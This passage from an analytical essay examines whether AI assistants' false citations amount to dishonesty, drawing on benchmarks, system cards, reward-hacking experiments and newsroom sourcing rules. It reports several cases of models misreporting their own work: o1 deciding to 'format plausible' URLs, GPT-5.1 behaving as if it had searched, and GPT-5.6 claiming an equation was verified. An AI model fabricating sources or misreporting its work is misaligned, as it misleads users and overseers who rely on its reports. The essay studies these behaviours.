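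The problem may be getting less common. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers that seriously confused opinion with fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% six months later, although this comparison is as rough as the one for sourcing.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied a task closer to a reporter's work. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025 they gave 10, 100 or all 300 documents to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so there were 40 answers. One of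 the researchers read every sentence and classified any hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that the documents do not support, by type and severity.

Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one error, with a rate of 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Almost none of the errors fit the standard categories, such as a wrong number or date. Many were unsupported descriptions of a source, such as the claim that an article was "written for a general audience." Others were what Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, as when a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers was restated as fact. Some answers hedged with "is seen as" without naming who held the view.

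The study is small, and Hagar and colleagues call its results directional. Gemini had six faulty answers and NotebookLM two, out of 15 each, a gap that chance could easily produce. The paper's results section lists 10 answers for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT, but its methods section reverses those numbers. The error counts support the methods section. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, so six faulty answers from Gemini, two from NotebookLM and four from ChatGPT make 36 errors. The paper also reports five "alarming" errors, 14% of the total, which fits 36. About two thirds of all the errors would then come from six Gemini answers. Hagar and colleagues saw both patterns in more than one kind of tool, but their estimate of how common the patterns are depends heavily on a single model from 2025.

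The paper's conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is also too generous. Several of the errors were fabricated quotations, and ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentions. The practical advice is more convincing. A fact-checker who verifies only names, dates and figures could pass an answer full of attribution drift, because the senator did say what the answer presents as fact. To catch the drift, the checker also has to identify whose claim each sentence makes.

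## When a false citation is dishonest and when it is only wrong

Crediting a quotation to the wrong speaker can be a simple mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, credited the model with a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the quotation a day after publication and noted the change at the front of the document. An audit would count this misattribution the same way as a deliberate one.

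The argument for using such counts to measure honesty anyway has three premises:

1. An assistant that cites a source asserts that the source supports the claim. It also asserts something about its own work: that it found the claim there, or at least checked it.
2. It is dishonest to assert either of these things against what one represents as true, or to imply that one has looked when one has not.
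3. False citations mostly come about in one of these two ways.

If all three premises hold, the share of false citations measures dishonesty. The third is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### What a link claims about the assistant's work

The first half of premise 1 is hard to dispute, but the second half depends on the setting. Khan and Bhuyan call the citation marker "a promise about provenance." Wallat and colleagues cite a dictionary definition of "attribute", which is to explain something by indicating a cause. They conclude that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or give no citation.

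That seems too strict as a general rule, since it would also rule out the footnotes that human authors add for things they already know. A weaker version, that whoever cites a page as evidence has at least seen it, is easier to defend. Even this doesn't apply to every link. Someone who asks for five books on bicycle theft wants books that exist and are about bicycle theft, and would hardly feel deceived to learn that the assistant hadn't read them. But an assistant that writes "I searched the *Courier*'s archive and found this article" makes an explicit claim about its work, which is false if it ran no search.

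If separate software adds the links after the model writes its answer, the model has made no claim about sources. If those links misrepresent where the answer came from, the company that designed the system is responsible, and training the model to be honest would not change the links.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions about Harnwick, with one citation per answer, and an audit finds ten false citations for each.

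The first assistant opens every page it cites but sometimes misreads one, for example by giving the station's 31 percent as the citywide figure. The second never opens a page. It learned in training what the *Courier*'s web addresses and stories look like, so it makes up a likely link for each answer. In 90 cases the page happens to exist and support the sentence.

Both assistants have an error rate of 10%. But if readers take a link to mean that the assistant saw the page, the second assistant misleads them all 100 times, and the audit counts only the ten wrong citations. The first assistant misleads nobody about its work, so its ten errors are mistakes rather than dishonesty. The audit therefore overstates the first assistant's dishonesty and understates the second's by a factor of ten. Improving the second assistant's memory would lower its error rate without making it more honest.

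This verdict on the second assistant depends on whether it could tell that it was guessing. If it is an agent with a search tool, its input includes a record of its searches, which shows that it never opened the *Courier*'s page. If it has no tools, it may have no way to distinguish a remembered address from an invented one. In a libel case like Masson's, a public figure can win by showing that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A model that can tell its reference is a guess, and presents it without a warning, seems reckless in roughly this sense, while a model that can't tell is only wrong. At least some models can apparently tell some of the time, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in Topaz and colleagues' test.

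The first assistant isn't necessarily honest either. It could have noticed that the figure was for the station and written "Harnwick" anyway because the user had asked about Harnwick, and the audit would record the same error.

### A narrow and a broad definition of deception

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a model lies only if it makes a statement that contradicts its own belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. The benchmark counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive.

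Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times to establish what the model believes. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions also test whether that belief is stable. A judge model extracts the position in each reply, and software compares the positions. A reply under pressure that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy, which is scored separately.

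Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scenarios are meant to provoke lies, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary answers today. The opposite correlations are still strong evidence against treating an accuracy score as an honesty score.

The method can fail to penalize a model for inventing citations. Suppose testers asked the model, in neutral conversations, whether the newspaper published the article in the invented *Courier* link. If the model consistently answered no, the citation was a lie. If it consistently answered yes, the model was honest but inaccurate. If its answers varied, Ren and colleagues would classify it as having no belief and would not count a lie. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that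 invents references about which it has no stable view would get a perfect score. Models are likely to have no stable view about obscure references. The benchmark also leaves out omissions, and it builds the intent to mislead into the scenario instead of testing for it.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception much more broadly, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever the model itself believes. It calls deception behavioral if it is a side effect of training, and strategic if the model selected the misleading output to advance an objective. An invented citation is its standard example of behavioral deception. To call a case strategic, the paper requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and chose the output for that reason.

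They also distinguish three ways to mislead about sources: fabrication (fake citations and invented quotes), omission (undisclosed origins), and distortion (real citations used out of context). The two definitions differ on most of the ways the Harnwick answer could go wrong.

| What the assistant did | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the station's figure as the city's | Not a lie | Deception only if such errors are systematic |
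| Composed the *Courier*'s address with no stable view on whether the page exists | Not a lie | Fabrication |
| Had only the police press release open and wrote that it had read the *Courier* | A lie, if it represents which page it read | Fabrication |
| Gave the police's figure without mentioning that it came from the police | Outside the test | Omission |
| Cited the *Courier* accurately for the fall at the station and left out its report that thefts rose elsewhere | Outside the test | Distortion |

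The broad definition serves readers better, because a reader who acts on a fake source is no better off if the model had no belief about it. It also covers the last two rows, which benchmarks mostly neglect. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on distortion.

But the broad definition makes honesty hard to separate from accuracy. An outdated train timetable systematically induces false beliefs, and nobody thinks it is dishonest. Under this definition, inferring deception from error rates is almost automatic because premise 3 is no longer needed, but the conclusion then means little more than that readers end up misinformed. If honesty means that a model's statements match what it represents as true, including about its own work, the third row is the clearest case of dishonesty. Whether the second row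 is dishonest depends on whether the model could tell that it was guessing.

### Evidence that models knowingly invent sources

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's monitor for this reasoning flagged 0.8% of responses from o1-preview, an early version, as deceptive. In 0.38% of responses, the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. This happened mainly when users asked for articles, websites or books that the model could not look up.

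In OpenAI's example, a user wanted more references about brownies. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve actual addresses and so "should format plausible ones." It then listed a recipe with a link to a well-known baking site, followed by eleven more references that do not exist.

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no case of the model deceiving users for a reason other than satisfying their request. This is a weak defense of fake links, which don't satisfy a request for references. When someone later asked o1-preview what people want in this situation, it answered that they generally expect valid addresses. A better defense is that "plausible" can mean "reasonable." Models remember many real addresses from training, so the model may have been making its best guess at the address of a page it thought existed. The example is therefore fairly good evidence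 that the model treated the links as unverified, but weaker evidence that it treated them as false. Even so, presenting unverified links as references misleads users about the work the model did.

More recent evidence mostly concerns models' false claims about the work they did, without an invented source. According to an OpenAI text quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator "while behaving as if it had searched." This made up most of the model's deceptive behavior in actual use. Someone auditing only the answers could easily miss it, since the calculation may well be right.

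In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports no sign of this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed real ChatGPT conversations with the new model and found that it misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often. Fabricated facts, which presumably include invented sources, seem to have become somewhat more common, though the rate is still very low and OpenAI considers its judge for this category less precise. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of these changes could be chance.

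The card also describes a case from within OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although, according to the monitor's summary, "it knew it had not." When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had assigned the expected result instead of computing it. "Knew" is the monitor's interpretation, but the script is independent evidence that the equation was never verified.

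Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview use a similar kind of evidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the model's system card, describes prompts that seem to call for a tool the model does not have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote a fake command and a fake result, as if a database had returned one. Testers can score this without knowing what the model believes, because they know there was no database.

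Anthropic treats hallucination as more than a lack of knowledge, and reports it in the alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5's system card, alongside sycophancy and self-initiated risky behavior. A model that knows more is also not necessarily better at admitting ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but 15th in a measure of how often models admit ignorance or refuse instead of answering incorrectly.

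Published principles are less specific than these tests. OpenAI's summary of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a heading "Seek the truth together," under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. An invented reference clearly goes against that, but the principle is too general to settle whether a model may cite a page it never opened.

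### Finding out what a model represents as true

A chain of thought is useful evidence but doesn't always show what the model will do. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools that failed, the model's reasoning often described the failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but the final answer sometimes presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases. It is also unclear whether to call them lies, since the reasoning contains no decision to mislead.

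*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, given everything in the conversation before its answer. It lists three kinds of evidence for such a belief: the context, the model's answers to neutral questions, and beliefs that researchers have trained into it. The context is probably the best evidence when a search agent cites a source. If the agent's input contains the police press release and no article from the *Courier*, testers have good reason to think the agent believes its source is the press release.

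A simpler method, described in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), is to ask the model in a follow-up question whether it made any factually inaccurate or biased statements in its last response. A second version presents the response as another model's work, which removes one possible reason to defend it. But a model that had no stable view of a reference when it wrote it may still not have one when asked, and it could answer "yes" because the question suggests that something was wrong.

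Other researchers use detectors that read a model's internal activations. So far these work best in the easiest cases. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie. On models trained to lie, it fell to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such detectors on 8,916 responses in which models played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the detectors failed. An assistant told to write like a scholar is also playing a role that includes supplying references, so a detector that flags an invented reference as a lie would need separate validation on citations.

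### Testing whether an answer came from its source

Whether an answer came from the cited page is easier to test by experiment, because researchers can change the page. Studies define "faithful" differently. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, a citation is faithful if the source supports the claim, but Wallat and colleagues also require that the model made the claim partly because of the source.

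They derive two tests from this. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it some other way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should not change unless the answer does.

Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a model built for answering from documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They take this as a sign that the model matches words to find a citation for an answer it already has. The standard procedure for Command R+ may encourage this, because the model writes the answer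 once without citations and then again with them.

These percentages appear to cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the original phrase came back in the new answer. If the remaining cases all count as no effect, 57% becomes 36 to 40%.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

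For relevant but uncited passages, this happened with 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the three sets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The control also revealed a problem with the version that uses passages the model has already cited for another sentence, because the model will usually keep citing such a passage somewhere, whatever the researchers add to it. If Wallat and colleagues' 55% includes those citations, it is too high.

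Khan and Bhuyan then compared the same Qwen model with three agents that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original, and one did worse on the web questions by 3 percentage points. The study could have detected a change of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. All the models received the same five passages and could not search, although the agents had searched during training.

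A moved citation is hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the doctored passage, so citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. A more basic problem is that a model could take its answer from the Ledger article, as it should, but fail the test because it chose the label carelessly by matching words. Another model could answer from memory and still pass by reading the passages carefully and citing the best one. The test therefore measures how carelessly a model picks its labels, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the source caused the answer.

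The first of the two tests would be more direct. In the Harnwick example, researchers could change 31 percent to 27 percent in the *Courier*'s article and run the assistant again. If the answer still gives 31 percent with a link to the *Courier*, the figure came from somewhere else. This test can mislead when several documents contain the same fact, because a model that used two of them can still get the fact from one after the other changes. Other researchers look inside the model. *FACTUM* (2026) distinguishes what the model reads in the documents from what it recalls from training, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* also starts from how a model generates the citation.

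If readers take a citation as a statement about how the assistant produced its answer, a citation to a source it didn't use is false. It is dishonest only if the model has some representation of where its answer came from, and neither planting experiment tests whether it does. People are also often wrong about where they learned something.

### Whether post-training teaches models to invent references

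If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to invent them, which would be reward hacking. Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested this idea in four experiments, and Naboulsi registered the predictions before any model answered a question.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine in equal parts. A third ask for well-known works, a third for works that exist but are rarely cited, and a third for works that do not exist. Twelve model versions answered them from memory. Each of three model families had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and versions from three later stages of post-training. Each version answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in scholarly and legal databases, and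 a model judge with web search reviewed those the software could not confirm.

The first experiment compared training stages. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the last stage. Under the method as registered, without a later correction to the checking, it rose from 4.5% to 49.8%. Part of the rise occurred because post-trained models cite more. An answer without citations counts as free of fabrication, and base models cited something in only 5 to 21% of their answers, compared with 76 to 84% for the final versions.

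Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. Instead, the rise was about as steep for well-known works, and if anything steeper for them when Naboulsi added three more models. This may not be strong evidence against reward hacking as the explanation, since a reward that doesn't depend on whether a source exists gives a fake one the same score on any question.

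The timing of the rise is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Most of the rise has already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Models may have learned at this stage that good answers have references, without learning which references exist.

The second experiment kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. One version asked for at least two academic citations. The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation, before statistical adjustment.

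| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B, base | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base (added later) | 47.8% | 71.7% |
| The nine original post-trained versions | 39.5% | 68.9% |

The adjusted figures for the post-trained versions are 34.2% and 73.7%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The first three base models mostly stopped citing anything, so the fall in their figures is not a sign of restraint. The fourth base model behaved like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi could not determine why.

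This is the study's clearest result, but it has an ordinary explanation. Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model told to give two citations for a work that does not exist can comply only by inventing them. Naboulsi accepts that the experiment can't distinguish instruction following from reward hacking. Distinguishing them would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

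In the third experiment, Naboulsi used an 8-billion-parameter model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, on true and false general statements. The probe scored 0.947 at separating those statements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model's own real and fabricated citations it scored 0.434, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. The model's activations therefore differ between real and invented references, and question difficulty does not seem to explain the difference. The difference could reflect something like familiarity with a title, and Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows which references are fake.

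In the fourth experiment, Naboulsi tested what a careless evaluator would reward by training a small preference model only on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the author names look. When comparing answers from OLMo-2's base model and its final version, the preference model preferred the final version's answer 86% of the time. This fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations and that plausible details add almost nothing.

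The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second half is weaker. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties. OLMo-2's base model cited something in only 5% of its answers, so most of these pairs probably contain no citations, and therefore none that could look plausible. The preference model favored the post-trained answer in 38 of the 48 pairs that were not ties.

All four experiments depend on labels that mark citations as real or fabricated. One person, Naboulsi, made every label used to check the judge, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. In a sample of 150 citations, the judge's labels identified 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations labeled as fabricated really were. The judge also became stricter partway through, marking about half of the citations in later batches as fabricated, compared with 37% in the first. Naboulsi found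 no sign that this shift favored any training stage. The large differences between base and post-trained models should hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages may be off. The experiments also used openly available models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large companies' current models.

### What to add to an error rate

Many false citations come from misread pages, lost links or mistakes in the source itself, so premise 3 does not hold in general. A tester needs further measurements to learn anything about honesty from an error rate.

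For systems that search, the most useful one is a comparison of citations with the record of what the system received:

> Share of unseen sources = citations to pages the system never received ÷ all citations

The measure also counts citations that turn out to be sound. In the thought experiment, it is 0% for the assistant that misreads pages and 100% for the one that invents them, although both have an error rate of 10%. The measure alone does not establish dishonesty, because an assistant can say openly that a link comes from memory. The tester therefore also has to record what the assistant claims about its own work.

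Models without search leave no such record. Testers can instead ask the model in several neutral conversations whether a cited work exists, as in the MASK benchmark. They should report cases without a stable answer separately rather than count them as honest. They also need to know how often the model declines to give a source.

A third measurement is how the error rate changes with the incentive to provide a source. When a user seems eager for a source, a model should not misread pages much more often, but it might invent more references, as happened in Naboulsi's second experiment. To rule out instruction-following, the prompt would have to make clear that the user prefers no source to a fake one. If the model still invents more references when the user seems more eager, ignorance and instruction-following are both poor explanations.

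Some data for the first measurement already exist. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, about 5% of the addresses ChatGPT cited were not among its own search results. Users may have pasted in some of these, and others may have come from the model's training data. Very few counted as fabricated, but the fabrication check can't show whether ChatGPT had ever seen the pages.

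## Newsroom sourcing rules as tests for AI systems

Newspaper readers, like users of a language model, can't see how a statement was obtained, so news organizations have rules about what reporters must do before publication and what they must tell the reader. In its code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists to identify sources clearly, use original sources whenever possible and verify information before releasing it. Under the Reuters handbook, reporters give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact or clearly in the public domain. The Associated Press's news values normally call for more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and the BBC, in its editorial guidelines, is reluctant to rely on a single source of any kind.

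Editors wrote these rules for people who can use judgment, but a test needs a condition that an answer either meets or fails. The table gives such a condition for each of six common rules.

| Rule | Pass condition | Can software grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the source | The text names the person, organization or document behind each claim that is not common knowledge | Mostly, if the cited page makes the source clear |
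| Go to the original | If the page credits another report or document, the assistant opens that too, or states that its account is secondhand | Mostly, with a record of the pages it opened |
| Confirm independently | Each serious or disputed claim has two sources that did not get it from each other or from the same third party, or the answer states that there is only one | Partly: shared wording or ownership can rule out independence, but nothing on the page can establish it |
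| State the source's interest | The answer mentions what the source or its owner gains if readers believe the claim | With a list of known affiliations; otherwise a person has to |
| Separate fact from opinion | Each opinion has a named holder, and the assistant does not adopt it | Partly, with a model judge |
| Check before publication | The assistant opened every cited page and compared its claims with it before answering | The opening, yes; the comparison only through its results |

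Two of these rules can conflict. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Putin has been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland, according to the EBU's toolkit. When DW asked what Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources were Nvidia's own, and DW's reviewer thought the answer read like a press release. Gemini cited original sources both times, so a test that rewards only primary sources would give it full marks. In the Harnwick example, the original source of the figure may be a press release in which the police praise their own results. An answer can satisfy both rules by citing the original source and stating who published it and what they stand to gain.

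### Grading forms already in use

The BBC's first study graded AI answers against editorial values. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists rated the answers in seven areas: accuracy, attribution, impartiality, separation of fact from opinion, commentary, context and the handling of BBC content. The toolkit from the larger EBU study lists 38 kinds of failure, 14 of them about sourcing.

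The toolkit also lists the features of a good answer, most of which could serve as pass conditions. A well-sourced answer supports all its key claims with relevant, correctly attributed sources that contain the specific information and are reasonably easy to open. It also discloses a source's affiliations or partisanship. The toolkit requires answers to signpost opinions clearly and attribute them accurately.

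These lists cover naming, interest and opinion well, and original sources in part, through the item on agency reports. But none of the 38 failures is about sources that share an origin. The closest is an inappropriate number of sources, either too many or too few. The toolkit also has no condition for what the assistant did before it answered, because the graders saw only the answers. The EBU argues that users must be able to check the claims because no editor oversees them. This leaves readers to do a check that a newsroom would do before publication, but the survey figures on clicking suggest that few do it.

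Some of the toolkit's items need very little judgment. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. A program that reads publication dates could have flagged the error. But the EBU says that whether a source has adequate editorial control is "inherently a question of judgement." One of its examples is a Reddit discussion that ChatGPT cited to explain why eastern Germany votes for the AfD party. A reporter might reject that page as evidence about the region but accept it as evidence of what some people there think.

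Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has added a condition that newspapers never needed, which is consistency across repeated answers. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

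A newspaper prints one version of an article for all its readers, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, so one properly sourced answer is weak evidence that the next will be too. If an assistant names its sources properly in 90% of its answers and each answer is independent, it has only a 48% chance of doing so seven times in a row (0.9⁷). A sourcing test should therefore repeat each question and report how often the answers pass.

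Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots also differed in how openly they attributed claims to sources. The transparency criterion covers attribution, uncertainty, the assistant's limitations and the line between fact and opinion, so a developer would need the separate grades, rather than a single score, to see which of these failed and fix it.

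A study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, has the same problem with combined criteria on a larger scale. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. If failing on accuracy means containing a factual error, more than half of the answers failed only on bias or source selection. Reasonable graders are most likely to disagree on those two criteria, so the 90% figure depends heavily on who did the grading.

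It is also unclear what pass rate to expect, because newspapers often fail too. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed about 4,800 people who had been sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers. These sources found errors in 61% of the stories. That is higher than the EBU's 45%, but Maier's figure includes small errors and complaints about emphasis, and people know more about a story they appear in than an outside grader does. The EBU's figure for answers with any problem at all, 81%, is a closer but still poor match.

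Maier's result is a reason to be wary of claims that assistants fall short of journalism, since the EBU graded only AI answers. Journalists' own lapses aren't a reason to drop the rules. In a fair comparison, journalists would write short, sourced answers to the same questions, and graders would score these mixed with the AI answers, all unlabeled. This would also show how strict the graders are.

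### Finding the source inside an article

To grade whether an answer names the right source, software must first identify who said what on the cited page. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this on 34 stories from 20 publishers. Six graduate students marked the statements that came from a source, and Vincent reviewed and corrected their work, leaving 557 statements.

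Six models then had to find the statements and label each one with the source's type, name, title and justification. The types were named person, named organization, document, anonymous source and unnamed group. The justification is what the article tells readers about why the source belongs in the story. For example, a story about holiday crowds at San Francisco's airport quoted a traveler named Katelin Tharp, who had just lost her seat on an overbooked flight. Gemini included that detail in its justification, but Claude left it out.

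| Model | Statements found | Type correct | Name correct | Justification correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.4% | 78.7% | 75.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% | 76.8% | 71.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.7% | 74.4% | 71.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.9% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 23.7% |

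The last three columns cover only the statements that a model found. Claude had the best score for type, but it missed nearly half of the statements, so it found and correctly classified only about 49% of the total, compared with about 63% for Gemini.

The first column makes the models look better because it has no penalty for extra statements, so a model that returned every sentence in the article could score 100%. The justification scores make the models look worse because they partly reflect which field a model put its text in. Models sometimes listed a person's title as the justification, and when Vincent and colleagues combined the title and justification fields, Claude's score rose from 36% to 51%.

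The paper's overall score is harder to interpret. Vincent and colleagues define it as the rate at which a model gets every attribute right, but Gemini's overall score is 42.6%, higher than its 37.3% for justifications alone. That is impossible under their definition, so they must have calculated the score another way. They also don't report how often two students agreed, so it is unclear how well a careful person would have done.

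The models are old, and current ones would probably find many more of the statements. The weakness with justifications still matters for anyone building a test, because these phrases often reveal a source's interest. For example, the *Courier* may mention in passing that Roth proposed the guarded parking. A grader that overlooks the phrase won't detect that the answer left out Roth's interest.

Leaked documents caused a different mistake. When an employee sends a reporter an internal email that quotes an executive, the employee is the source and should be labeled anonymous. With early versions of the prompt, models labeled the executive as the source instead. Vincent and colleagues improved their results by writing longer definitions with examples and having the models search for one type of source at a time, starting with anonymous ones. They revised the prompts 40 times, apparently while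 looking at the models' mistakes, so the models may perform worse on unfamiliar articles.

### Interests that the answer leaves out

The clearest evidence on disclosure comes from an audit published on September 25, 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, but the chatbots identified a cited site as partisan in only one answer.

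The rule about interest applies only when an answer uses a source that has an interest. The 48.2% corresponds to 81 answers, so at most one in 81 passed. That rate is very low, and the exact number of prompts hardly affects it. The ranking of the chatbots is much weaker evidence. The published percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which means that ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, and Grok in 7. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be due to chance.

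The 48.2% figure is also a poor estimate for ordinary election questions if NewsGuard wrote its prompts around topics the twelve sites had covered. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the gap isn't good evidence that the chatbots favor the left.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed partisan sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and such an audit is good advertising for it. Outsiders can still check the central finding by looking up who owns the sites and reading the answers. NewsGuard has also helped produce results that are less useful for selling its product. In an experiment it ran with the American broadcaster NPR, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories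 spread by foreign states, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries in search results did worse, but still pushed back most of the time.

A chatbot can cite a partisan site without spreading falsehoods, because an article on a campaign's site can be accurate. The technology site Slashdot summarized the audit under the headline *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), but the published figures are counts of citations and disclosures, not false statements. The reader lacks the information needed to judge what the site may have left out.

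A list of affiliations would solve much of this problem for known publishers. The Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator look like local newspapers, but according to Novaknown, the organizations behind them are American Independent Media and the Republican-aligned group One Nation. A local newspaper had already reported these ties in August, and software could add this information to any answer that cites either site. Individual speakers are harder to cover with a list. In an answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he is a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

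For some sites, nobody outside knows who owns them. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT had cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in an answer about a close House race in Michigan. The Beacon labels its pages as news articles but has published only 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. NPR could not find or reach the operators, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. An assistant can't state an unknown interest, so an answer that says the owner is unknown should also pass. Better still, the assistant could mention that every story is about the same candidate, which software can find by counting.

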